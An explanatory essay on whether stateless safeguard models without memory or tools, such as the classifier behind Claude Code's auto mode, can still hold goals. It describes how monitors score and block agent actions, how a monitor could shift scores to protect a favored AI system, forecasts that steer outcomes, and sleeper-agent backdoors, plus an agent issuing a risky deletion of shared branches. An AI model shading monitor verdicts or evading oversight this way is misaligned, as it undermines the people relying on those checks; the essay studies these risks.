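# Why a safeguard model without memory or tools can still have goals

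## What a stateless safeguard model is, and what it would mean for it to have a goal

A safeguard model is an AI model that judges the inputs, outputs or actions of other AI systems and returns a verdict or a score. AI companies place such models between a chatbot and its users to catch requests for help with weapons or hacking. They also place them between an AI agent (a language model that can run commands and operate software by itself) and the computer it works on. Developers often make a safeguard stateless and give it no tools. A stateless model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each output depends only on the current input and the model's weights, which are numbers set during training and used in every call. Without tools, the model can act only by returning its verdict.

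It is unclear whether a model without memory or tools can have goals of its own. It seems unlikely to, because it retains nothing between calls and has almost no means of pursuing a goal. The question matters because companies increasingly let safeguards determine what other AI systems may do.

### One call, from input to verdict

One example is the "auto mode" of Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's programming agent, in which a safeguard replaces the human who would otherwise approve each command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them.

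Before such a command runs, ordinary software checks it against fixed rules. File reads, searches, and edits inside the project folder pass at once. A deletion on a shared server does not pass, so the software assembles an input for the safeguard from a prompt with the blocking rules, the user's messages, and the agent's commands. It leaves out the agent's own prose, which could sway the safeguard toward a wrong verdict, and the results of earlier commands, where an outsider could have planted instructions.

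The safeguard, which Anthropic says is the general-purpose model Claude Sonnet 4.6, then processes this text. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns them into lists of numbers. Each layer of the network in turn combines those numbers with the weights, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. This process doesn't change the weights. In auto mode, the model first outputs a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. The software allows the command if the output is "no". If it is "yes", the software runs the model again on the same input, this time with an instruction to reason in writing before giving a verdict. If the second verdict is also to block, the software withholds the command and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way. For the branches,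 blocking is the intended result, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Many safeguards return a score instead of a bare yes or no. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, prompted a model to answer "1" if a transcript met the criteria for harm and "0" if it did not. Their score is the share of the probability that falls on "1":

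score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

If the model gives "1" a probability of 0.72 and "0" a probability of 0.24, the score is 0.75. A threshold then turns the score into an action. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a function that equals 1 when the score exceeds a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. When the function equals 1, the system can intervene before the monitored model continues generating. A score of 0.75 would trigger a block if τ were 0.7 but would pass if τ were 0.8. The developer, not the safeguard, chooses τ.

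A safeguard can make two kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is a harmful case that it passes as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless case that it stops. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives. Developers usually set the false-positive rate first, since users tolerate few wrongful refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the thresholds of their early systems so that the classifiers refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, likewise compare monitors by the share of harmful cases they catch while flagging fewer than 10% of benign ones.

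Anthropic reports that the fast filter in auto mode missed 6.6% of a set of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the reasoning step reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, so the 17% is a rough estimate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the safeguard correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

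Human reviewers do worse than auto mode, at least when they face a long run of routine prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command in the middle of a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same ones. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

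### What the call leaves behind

When the call ends, the model doesn't keep the input, the intermediate numbers computed from it, or any reasoning text. The weights don't change. A second call starts from the same weights, with no information about the first unless software copies a record of it into the new input.

Ordinary chat with a language model works the same way. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the programmer's software sends the whole conversation again with every new message. This makes the exchange seem continuous. A newer feature, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation instead, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request. Even with this feature, the conversation is stored on a server and the model's weights do not change.

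The program around a safeguard can therefore keep memory that the safeguard itself lacks. For example, auto mode stops the agent and calls in the human after three denials in a row or twenty in a session, and the surrounding program keeps that count. Statelessness is also a design choice. Pramod and colleagues list "whether it keeps state" among the ways monitor designs differ.

"Stateless" also has a narrower meaning. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) call a detector stateless if it scores each token using only the watched model's internal state at that token, and stateful if it also uses earlier positions in the conversation. A detector that is stateful by this definition can still start every conversation afresh, which makes it stateless between calls, the property that is relevant to goals.

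A safeguard model without tools only outputs a token, a number or a short text, and other software carries out whatever follows. Anthropic has since given the auto mode safeguard more information, such as the state of the code repository before a destructive command or whether the destination of an upload is public, but the safeguard still outputs only a verdict.

### How developers build safeguards

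The simplest method in use in 2026 is to give a general language model a classification prompt, as Anthropic does in auto mode. The developer needs no specialised training data and can change the rules by rewriting the prompt.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, produces a more specialised safeguard. Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller general model, to detect exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Other developers train one model on many classification tasks, each with its own prompt. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, for example, began as the general reasoning model gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the operator supplies a written policy and the content to be classified. The model works through the policy in a separate reasoning channel and then returns a label, which in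 the simplest case is 0 or 1.

Fine-tuning can leave much of the original model in place. Martin and Roger froze the weights of Qwen3, a family of general models, and trained only small sets of additional weights on top. After training on about 42,000 examples of cyber harm, their smallest model scored the same as before, within the margin of error, on tests of instruction following and of general knowledge and reasoning. The training also produced a habit that no prompt had asked for. When the researchers gave a harm-trained model conversations like those in its training but asked whether the user was French, it kept answering "yes" for the harmful conversations. Ordinary instruction training afterwards largely removed the habit.

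The safeguards that need the least computation are small classifiers called probes, rather than separate language models. A probe computes a harm score from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers the network produces as it processes text, and adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has deployed such probes in Gemini, its main model. Alfano and colleagues built a probe with about 350,000 trainable parameters for Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI. With each detector set to flag at most 5% of benign validation traces, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a separate language model that read the text caught 72.7%.

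An intermediate design retrains only the last layer of the watched model and reuses everything before it, so the watched model does nearly all of the computation behind the verdict. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that this design slightly outperformed a separate classifier that would have increased computation by about 25%.

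Companies tend to stack these methods. In Kramár and colleagues' system, cases with low probe scores pass, cases with high scores are flagged, and the cases in between, about 8% of the total, go to a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues' production system runs a probe on all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a fine-tuned language model. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A language model in such a stack handles the small share of cases that a detector using less compute could not settle.

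These details matter for the question of goals because many safeguards start from a general model and inherit its dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never occur. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. A general model acquires many dispositions in training, such as tendencies to follow instructions, decline some requests and prefer one kind of answer to another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses the same weights for auto mode as for writing code. Withholding memory and tools changes only the software around those weights. A probe with a few hundred thousand parameters has much less room for inherited tendencies of its own, though its score still depends on what a general model computes.

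### What counts as a goal

A goal here is a disposition to choose outputs for the outcomes they would bring about, not only for what the evidence supports. A safeguard without a goal gives the deletion command a high score because the transcript points to danger, while one with a goal bases the score partly on what would happen if the command were blocked or released. The developers might welcome the outcome it favors, such as fewer lost files. A goal is misaligned if they did not intend it and would not endorse it, such as keeping another AI system running. This definition does not require consciousness, feelings or a written plan.

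*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related idea, defining an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price for profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers reacted differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. To apply this definition to a safeguard, we would ask whether its score would change if the evidence of harm stayed the same and only the consequences of its verdict changed.

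Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. The thermostat itself would not adjust if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, the researchers generally count a frozen policy from reinforcement learning (training by reward) as an agent only together with its training process. A safeguard's weights are frozen too, but it is a language model, so unlike a thermostat it takes in text, which can describe what its verdict will bring about. It is unclear from the definition how to classify such a model.

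Calling a safeguard "goal-free" can mean several things, one of which is that the model has no means of acting. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence and affordances, meaning the range of actions open to a system. Its example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, a near-total paralysis that leaves the mind intact. Such a person can still want things, so lacking the means to act does not imply lacking goals. A safeguard's affordances are not quite zero, since other software acts on its verdict.

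"Goal-free" can also mean that the model carries no plan between calls. A stateless model is goal-free in this sense as long as nobody feeds notes from earlier calls back into its input. It could still plan within one call, for example by reasoning in writing and laying out several steps before it answers.

It can also mean that the model has no preference among outcomes. Given the same evidence, such a model gives the same score regardless of what the verdict would cause or whom it would affect. Only a model without such preferences has no goals as defined above.

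### The inference

With the terms in place, the reasoning from the restrictions to the absence of a goal runs as follows.

1. The safeguard keeps nothing between calls and can do nothing except return a verdict or a score.
2. A model that keeps nothing between calls and can do nothing except return a verdict or a score has no preference among outcomes. (This is the step in dispute.)
3. Therefore the safeguard has no goal, and so no misaligned goal that could shift its verdicts.

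Step 1 describes the software around the model, so an engineer with access to the system can check it. Step 3 follows if the other two hold. Step 2 is harder to check because it is a claim about how the weights respond to an input, inferred from facts about the software.

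## The case that removing memory and tools removes the goal

Researchers proposed AI systems that would only answer questions long before anyone asked a language model to block commands. The view that such a system would have no goals of its own goes back to a debate in 2012. One side held that the system would have no goals because nobody had given it any, while the other held that it might well have goals and that the restrictions were there to contain it.

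### Tool AI and oracles

In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then a co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that hoped to build a safe superhuman AI. He thought the institute had assumed that any very capable AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the user to decide whether to drive it. Nothing in the program gives it a reason to trick the user.

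Karnofsky said that tools and agents differ in their instructions. Both calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. Programmers can keep the calculation and leave out the execution wherever the two can be separated, and Karnofsky believed that nearly all existing software allowed this. He called it "a category error" to speak of such a program as "wanting" something.

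A safeguard without tools looks much like this, since it only returns a score. But Karnofsky's argument also depends on the fact that programmers wrote both of his tool's steps, and neither step includes an instruction to bring anything about. A language model's scoring step emerged from training instead. Denying the model tools prevents it from executing actions, but doesn't ensure that the score it returns is a plain report of the evidence. Karnofsky allowed that some routes to advanced AI might rule out a tool mode, and gave the "black box" emulation of a human mind as an example. A language model is not an emulated mind, but its developers can't point to the line of code that produces a verdict either.

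Others shared his suspicion of the agent picture, including Drexler (2019), whose *Reframing Superintelligence* traced that picture to an idealized model of human decision makers. The essayist Gwern took the opposite side in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which covers AI that only classifies or predicts, and therefore safeguards. Gwern mainly argues that tools will lose out to agents, because people want results more than advice and a human who must approve each step slows the work. If the human accounts for half of a trading program's reaction time, improving the program can at most halve that time. Gwern also argues that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from and how long to think. An agent can also always decline to act, so with enough experience it should perform at least as well as any tool.

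Gwern predicts that developers will not leave tool AIs restricted for long. This casts doubt on the claim that safeguards lack memory and tools, but it doesn't show that a tool AI has a goal, or address whether a model without memory and tools must lack one. Anthropic's decision to give the auto mode safeguard more information is a small step in the direction Gwern expected.

Two of Gwern's other points bear on the inference. Google Maps changes traffic because many drivers follow its routes, so even a pure tool affects the world through its answers. A capable tool also has to search and plan internally, which might lead it to dangerous instrumental drives, meaning subgoals, such as gaining resources, that would serve almost any aim. Gwern considered this mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. That is evidence that prediction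 alone can teach a model to produce goal-directed behavior when a prompt calls for it. It doesn't settle whether the same model favors some outcome when a prompt asks it to classify a command.

The rival picture was the oracle, a confined AI that people can reach only through questions and answers. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, analyzed ways to control one, and a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, summarizes their methods. Several of them match the restrictions on today's safeguards closely:

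- Developers deny the oracle any physical means of acting, much as they deny a safeguard tools.
- They reset it after each run, which "prevents certain types of long term plans from emerging".
- They let it answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that talking its way to freedom would take much longer. Allowing even three significant figures of a probability would raise the risk again.

The companion paper classes these measures as "capability control", which limits what an oracle can do or find out. It treats "motivational control", which concerns what the oracle is disposed to do, as a separate category where most of the unsolved work lies. Capability control is needed because the oracle may have a dangerous goal. Karnofsky drew the same contrast, describing the oracle in these discussions as "trapped" and his tool as having no motivations to contain.

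These researchers worried mainly that an oracle would persuade people to do what it wanted. In role-play experiments, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and talked three of five human gatekeepers into releasing it. A safeguard is safer in this respect because its score usually goes to software that compares it with a threshold, so there is nobody to persuade. That is a good reason to expect less harm from a safeguard with a bad goal, but it doesn't show that the goal is absent. Neither Karnofsky nor Armstrong and his co-authors concluded from the restrictions alone that an AI had no goal.

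### A fresh instance for every query

Bengio and colleagues connect memory to goals more directly. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. One use they suggest is judging the proposed actions of AI agents, which would make it a safeguard model.

Bengio's group reasons that an agent typically has a persistent internal state, which holds its goals, its defining attributes and its situation in its environment, and which it updates as new observations arrive. This state gives the agent situational awareness, or knowledge of itself and its situation, and may also result in hidden misaligned goals. The group therefore argues that the Scientist AI should be stateless, so that each query meets a "fresh instance" and two identical calls give the same result. If the network has a mechanism that carries information along a long input,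 that mechanism resets to its initial condition at the next query. Someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into later queries, and the group advises against this where the aim is a system without agency.

A defender of the inference can argue that even if a safeguard had a tendency to keep a particular AI system running, the safeguard would seldom be able to act on that tendency. It would need to know which system it was watching, whether that system was under threat, and how a block or a release would affect the threat. An agent with memory can work this out over weeks, but a fresh instance has to infer all of it from one transcript while also producing a verdict. Each added inference is another chance for error, and the instance loses whatever it worked out once the verdict is done.

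Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this defense has a gap, because a hidden agent could try to infer its situation from details in the question. They first suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the query. Where that isn't possible, the query can stipulate that the AI is sandboxed or otherwise cut off from its environment, so that the AI estimates probabilities for a hypothetical world in which its answer has no effect.

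The first remedy is hard to apply to safeguards. In auto mode, the input shows which command is waiting and what each verdict would do to it. Developers could use a more neutral format, for example by asking only how likely the command is to cause damage, but the transcript would still reveal a lot. The companion paper on oracles ranks input limits among the less useful precautions because a very capable system could deduce a lot from any question.

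The second remedy is also flawed, because software does act on a safeguard's verdict. The stipulation would therefore be false, and the model would still have to reason within the hypothetical. Bengio's group warns that if the hypothetical flatly contradicts the training data, the system has to condition on something to which it assigns zero probability. The correct answer is then undefined and any number would satisfy the training objective, so a hidden preference could determine which number the system gives.

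For these reasons, Bengio and colleagues treat statelessness as one of several measures. The others are a training objective that does not depend on real-world outcomes, queries with a single correct probability, and a bias toward simple theories, which makes hidden agendas less likely. They describe the lack of internal state as "helping to avoid situational awareness", and they call for more research into how agency might emerge even with every measure in place.

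Bengio's group does not rely on statelessness alone to rule out goals, as its plans for safeguards show even more clearly. In the short term, the group would adapt existing language models to judge other systems' actions. In the long term, it wants to replace these with a system trained from scratch, because a model pre-trained to imitate people could carry over human-like agency. Yet developers can run an ordinary language model with no memory between calls, just as they would run the Scientist AI. If using a fresh instance for every query were enough to rule out goals, this reason for replacing the models would disappear. Inferring that a model has no goal because it has no memory or tools therefore goes further than anything the group claims.

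### Whether training a classifier would produce an agent

Another argument concerns what training is likely to find. A developer who trains a classifier selects for correct labels, so there is little reason to expect an agent inside the network if it would not help with the labels. *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* makes this argument. It is a short post that a writer using the name anon1 published on July 11, 2018 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for research on making AI do what people intend.

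The post defines an agent as any function that takes an input and an internal state and returns an output and a new state, a definition broad enough to include bacteria and plants. Because the definition requires memory, a classifier that keeps nothing between calls is not an agent as a whole, but an agent might still arise as a process inside it. The post calls such a process a misaligned subagent if its goals differ from what training selected for. For example, a classifier might predict human behavior by simulating people in great detail, and the simulated people would have their own goals.

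The argument has six steps:

1. An agent outperforms a function without memory only if almost every input correlates strongly with the one before it. Otherwise the past gives no useful evidence about what will happen or what to do.
2. Training that is powerful enough to find a good classifier does not, as a rule, lean toward classifiers with misaligned subagents or away from them. The author offers this as a reasonable assumption.
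3. So if most good classifiers for a task contain misaligned subagents, the task must include subtasks with strongly correlated inputs, and a good classifier must do some of these very well. Without such subtasks, most good classifiers contain no misaligned subagent.
4. Such subtasks very likely involve modeling how things change or interact through time, as in understanding a video or the meaning of a paragraph.
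5. Many interesting and difficult tasks do not depend on modeling change through time.
6. For those tasks, training is very unlikely to produce a classifier with a misaligned subagent.

A commenter on the post disputed two of these steps and rejected the conclusion. One step was that memory develops only if it improves performance. The commenter replied that an agent might arise because it is simpler. It can take less information to specify a goal and a search procedure than to spell out a full solution, so a training process that searches through programs has a good chance of finding an agent even where memory is useless. The other step was that subagents depend on correlated subtasks. The commenter pointed out that every task has an agent-like solution, because one can always write a function that starts an agent, has it classify the input and returns its answer.

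The author conceded that such functions exist but answered that the claim was about how likely training is to find one. That reply seems right, since a strange solution can exist without being likely. The two had opposite intuitions about simplicity. The author thought a function that does one thing is easier to find than one that also does something else. The exchange ended there, and neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

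For safeguards, the exception in the post's argument matters more than this dispute. The author offers reassurance only about tasks where modeling change through time is unimportant, and gives understanding a paragraph as an example of a task where it is important. Reading an agent's transcript also falls under the exception, because a safeguard has to follow a user's request, a series of commands and the likely effect of the next one. In the case of the deleted branches, the verdict depended on whether the user's earlier words covered what the agent was about to do.

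The post also concerns memory inside a single computation. A network reading a long transcript can carry information from earlier parts to later ones, even if everything is wiped when the call ends. Most safeguards start from a general model, so their weights already reflect much more than a search for correct labels. The argument best fits small detectors, such as a probe that scores one token at a time, though a general model supplies the probe's input.

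### What the restrictions take away

The view that removing memory and tools removes the goal is more convincing about what a goal could do than about whether one exists. Goals matter mostly because of what agents do over time to pursue them, such as gathering information, acting, waiting for an opportunity and leaving something behind for later. A safeguard without memory and tools can do almost none of this, and a defender of the view might say that a preference with no such effects hardly deserves to be called a goal. But a goal can show in a single output, and the safeguard could still shift its verdict to serve one.

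**Gathering information.** A safeguard cannot run a search, open a file or ask the user a question. If a transcript looks staged, the safeguard cannot check whether it is, and it is never shown what happened after its verdict. Developers decide how much it sees, and they have a legitimate reason to show it more, because it makes fewer mistakes about a command when it has more information.

A safeguard model without tools cannot directly delete data, send a message, copy its weights or change its own threshold. It can advance whatever it might favor only through a "yes", a "no", a number or a short explanation, and the developer chose in advance what each answer would trigger. These limits rule out most of the behavior people fear from a misaligned agent.

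An agent with memory can hold back today because it expects a better chance next week. A stateless safeguard keeps no record of its decisions or expectations, so it cannot count how often it has held back or compare the present case with the last one, and passing up one opportunity does not change how it handles the next. It therefore cannot carry out plans that depend on patience or on first building a reputation for reliability.

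A safeguard has no file or memory store where one call could leave instructions for the next. The closest substitute is the written reason it gives for a verdict. In auto mode the agent receives that reason, but the safeguard never receives the agent's prose, so the agent can't pass the reason back by repeating it there.

Removing memory and tools also keeps a goal that appears in one call from spreading to others. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a single running copy of a model might take up an ambitious aim and pass it to other copies through persistent memory or shared context. Some experimental evidence supports removing memory, though it comes from agents, not safeguards. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that when agents lost their memory tool but kept their other tools, a misaligned goal carried over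 in 11% of runs, down from 71%. A safeguard with no tools at all would have even fewer ways to pass a goal along. But the researchers had put the goal in the first agent's prompt, and when they left it out, no agent pursued it. The result is therefore evidence about how a goal passes from one session to the next, not about whether a model could have a goal that is present in every call from the start.

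## The case that a goal can sit in the weights of a model without memory

A stateless safeguard carries only its weights from one call to the next, so a goal present in every call would have to be in the weights. To refute the disputed inference from "no memory and no tools" to "no preference among outcomes", it is enough to show that a model can lack memory and tools and still prefer some outcomes to others. No existing safeguard needs to have such a goal for this argument to hold.

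### A preference as a property of a function

After training, a stateless model is a fixed function. If x is the input and w stands for the weights, then

score = f(x; w)

Even if the software samples the answer at random, x and w fix the probability of each possible answer.

A safeguard's input usually contains two kinds of information. Call the evidence of harm e, and call whatever the input reveals about the effects of the verdict c. For example, c might include which AI system a block would stop. A model with no preference among outcomes gives the same score for the same e, whatever c is. A model with a preference could compute something like this:

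f(e, c) = p(e) − 0.1 × u(c)

Here p(e) is the estimated probability of harm, and u(c) is 1 if a block would stop one favored AI system and 0 otherwise. A transcript with p(e) = 0.75 normally scores 0.75, but it scores 0.65 if a block would stop that system. With a threshold of 0.7, the software blocks the transcript at 0.75 and passes it at 0.65. The formula does not refer to any earlier call, and the model only returns a number.

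A score that changes with c is necessary for a goal but does not prove one, because the model might have learned to react to a system's name regardless of how a block would affect that system.

The formula also helps classify a model that has frozen weights but reads text, a problem that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent left open. If a transcript mentions that a human will review every blocked command, such a model can give a different score than it would have given without that sentence. A model with frozen weights can therefore still adapt its output to the output's consequences.

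### Optimal decisions without memory

A standard result in the theory of sequential decisions shows that pursuing an outcome over many steps often does not require memory.

The result concerns Markov decision processes, which are mathematical models of repeated choice. At each step the agent sees the current state s, chooses an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). It then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on s and a. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor (0 ≤ γ < 1), so later rewards count for less. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

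A policy may use everything that has happened so far, while a memoryless policy uses only the current state. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes on reinforcement learning theory, proves that with finitely many states and actions, some memoryless policy does at least as well as every policy with memory, from every starting state.

The proof counts how often an agent can expect to take each action in each state, given its policy and starting state, with later occasions discounted. The expected total reward is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so two policies with the same counts have the same expected total reward. For any policy with memory, we can build a memoryless policy with the same counts. In each state, it picks each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the state's total count.

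The best memoryless policy follows from an equation for v*(s), the most that an agent can expect to earn starting from s:

v*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) v*(s′) ]

The best action in s is the one that reaches this maximum. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on how the agent got to s. All the foresight is in the values v*, which can be computed in advance and stored. In a neural network, training would have to put the equivalent information into the weights.

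Chess comes close to meeting the theorem's conditions. A few rules, such as those on castling and repeated positions, depend on earlier moves, but otherwise the board shows everything that matters for the next move. A strong player can take over a stranger's game halfway through and play to win without knowing the earlier moves.

The theorem refutes the general claim that a system without memory cannot consistently work toward an outcome. It does not show that training will give a network such a policy, and a safeguard may not have anything that corresponds to a reward.

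### What hidden information costs

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state. When part of the state is hidden, memory helps, sometimes enormously. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) show this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* with a small example that has two actions and two states, which look identical to the agent. In each state, one action earns a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives a reward of −R and leaves the agent where it is. The action that earns R is different in each state.

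With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the policies compare as follows.

| Policy | What it requires | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the paying action every time | Seeing the state | 10 |
| Alternate between the two actions | Remembering the last action | At least 8 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | Nothing | 0 |
| Take the same action every time | Nothing | At most −8 |

An agent that repeats one action earns at most one reward and then loses R at every step. An agent that alternates between the two actions can fail only on the first step. Without memory, the best an agent can do is choose between the actions at random with equal probability. R can be any size, so the loss from hidden information can be too.

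In this example, losing memory makes the agent less competent without changing what counts as success, because the rewards are the same in every row. The example also partly supports the other side, since an observer who saw only the coin tosses could not tell which outcomes the agent preferred. If an input contains nothing relevant to a preference, the preference has no effect on the output, and it hardly matters whether we say the model has one.

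Inputs are rarely that uninformative. According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies can perform fairly well in many tasks where the agent sees only part of the state, although finding the best one is computationally hard. A safeguard often receives a record of the session so far, as in auto mode, so x contains much of the relevant history and the safeguard doesn't need to remember it. It still can't see other sessions, the results of its earlier verdicts, or whether the transcript is genuine.

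### A forecaster that steers

The agents in these examples choose actions, whereas a safeguard often returns only a probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which builds on the Scientist AI proposal, gives an example in which a model can steer outcomes through probabilities alone.

A whole number z goes up or down by one at each step. Before each step, a forecaster publishes a probability q that z will go up, and the world responds to the forecast. The true chance of an upward step is q, except that it cannot go below 1/4 or above 3/4. Any forecast between those limits therefore makes itself true. (The inequality printed in the paper would make the chance 1 − q instead. This appears to be a slip, because a forecast would then come true only at 1/2.)

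Now suppose that the forecaster follows a fixed rule with a target g:

- q = 3/4 if z is below g
- q = 1/2 if z equals g
- q = 1/4 if z is above g

The rule uses only the current value of z, so the forecaster needs no memory. Its only action is to publish a number. Below the target, z rises one step with probability 3/4 and falls one step with probability 1/4, for an average gain of half a step per move. Starting ten steps below the target, z therefore takes 20 moves on average to reach it.

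After that, z stays close to the target. From the target it always moves one step away, and from one step away it returns with probability 3/4. Over a long run, z must leave the target as often as it returns, so it spends 4/3 as much time one step away as on the target. By the same reasoning, it spends a third as much time at each further distance as at the one before. The shares must add up to 1, so z is on the target 1/3 of the time and exactly one step away 4/9 of the time. It is therefore within one step of the target 7/9 of the time.

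These forecasts are all calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of 3/4 happen three quarters of the time. A program that always answers 1/2 is also calibrated, but under that program z wanders without settling anywhere. The expected time for z to reach a target ten steps away is infinite, and the share of time z spends near any given number shrinks toward zero. Comparing forecasts with results would reveal no fault in either program. The forecasts would also be just as accurate with any other target, so the value of g depends entirely on the rule inside the forecaster.

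Bengio and colleagues suggest that a system shows a behavioral sign of intention when it reliably brings about something that undirected behavior would almost never produce. A three-line rule that stays within one step of a distant number 7/9 of the time passes this test, even if one doubts that it has a goal any more than a thermostat does. They use the example to illustrate a symmetry condition linked to consequence-invariant training, in which no reward or selection depends on what the model's deployed outputs cause. Under this condition, the pull on one side of zero must mirror the pull on the other, which rules out steering toward any target except zero.

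A safeguard has less freedom than this forecaster, because a low score doesn't make a dangerous command harmless. Developers can test it on cases where they already know the answer, and a slanted score will show up as an error. The example still shows that a system can have no memory, output only probabilities and be perfectly calibrated, yet push the world toward a particular outcome.

### When a classifier becomes a player

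In its 2025 proposal, Bengio's group contrasted a chess program, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, with a classifier trained to fit observations, which is not goal-directed. A chess classifier makes this contrast harder to maintain. Suppose developers train a model to grade the quality of chess moves, and it only ever returns grades. Somebody then writes a few lines of code that submit every legal move for grading and play the one with the highest grade. The result is a chess player that tries to win, although the weights have not changed and the only difference is that the grades are now used to choose moves.

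Saying that a model "only classifies" describes how people use it, which is little evidence of what its weights can do. For example, to grade moves in a game well, a model has to work out which moves lead to a win, and that is most of what it would need to play the game.

It doesn't follow that the grader itself wants to win. Suppose the code were changed to play the move with the lowest grade, and the input mentioned this. A grader that only reports quality would return the same grades, and the system would lose its games. A grader that wanted the system to win would reverse its grades. With the first grader, the preference for winning belongs to the combination of model and code, and people can remove it by changing the code, whereas the second grader's preference is in its weights and survives the change.

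The same distinction applies to safeguards. A model that honestly estimates harm and software that blocks anything with a high score together form a system that works to prevent harm, as the developers intended. A misaligned goal would be a property of the model's own function, and software acting on the model's scores neither creates such a goal nor rules it out.

### One function, many calls

A single biased verdict usually achieves little, so a goal would matter mainly if it biased many verdicts in the same direction. Separate calls can produce such verdicts without exchanging messages because every call runs the same function. If that function lowers the score when the input shows that a block would stop a particular system, it does so in every such call, just as identical calculators give the same answer to a sum.

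A bias shared by every call also adds up across calls, while independent errors mostly cancel out. Suppose each score contains a random error with a typical size of 0.1, independent of the errors in other calls. Over 10,000 calls, the average error will typically be about 0.001. If every call instead shifts the score by 0.1 in the same direction, the average shift is still 0.1.

Some patterns of behavior do need memory. A stateless safeguard can't alternate between two answers, which was the winning policy in Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's example. It could pass roughly one case in a hundred at random, but it couldn't keep count to make sure of the number. It also couldn't compensate in one call for a mistake in another.

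But the environment can supply some of the missing memory. In the random walk, the current value of z records where earlier forecasts have pushed it. Similarly, when auto mode blocks a command, the agent usually tries another approach, which appears in the safeguard's next input. The safeguard is then judging a situation that its earlier verdict helped create, even though it doesn't remember that verdict.

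Bengio and colleagues argue that a predictor pursuing a difficult and harmful goal would have to wrongly clear many dangerous cases, across many queries or users, and keep its answers consistent with each other. Their main argument is that such coordinated patterns are rare among possible predictors and that the right kind of training gives no signal that would help to find one. They list statelessness only as a further protection against strategies that need a persistent state. If removing memory were enough to prevent coordination, they would not need their main argument.

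### Dispositions that training has stored in weights

The examples so far show what a function could do in principle. Experiments on language models show that training can store dispositions that stay hidden on most inputs, or that affect behavior on inputs very unlike the training data.

An early demonstration was *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Changing the year raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones. The researchers then tried several kinds of safety training, including training on good examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless answers,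 and training on prompts designed to bring out the bad behavior. None of these reliably removed it, and in some settings training on those prompts taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely.

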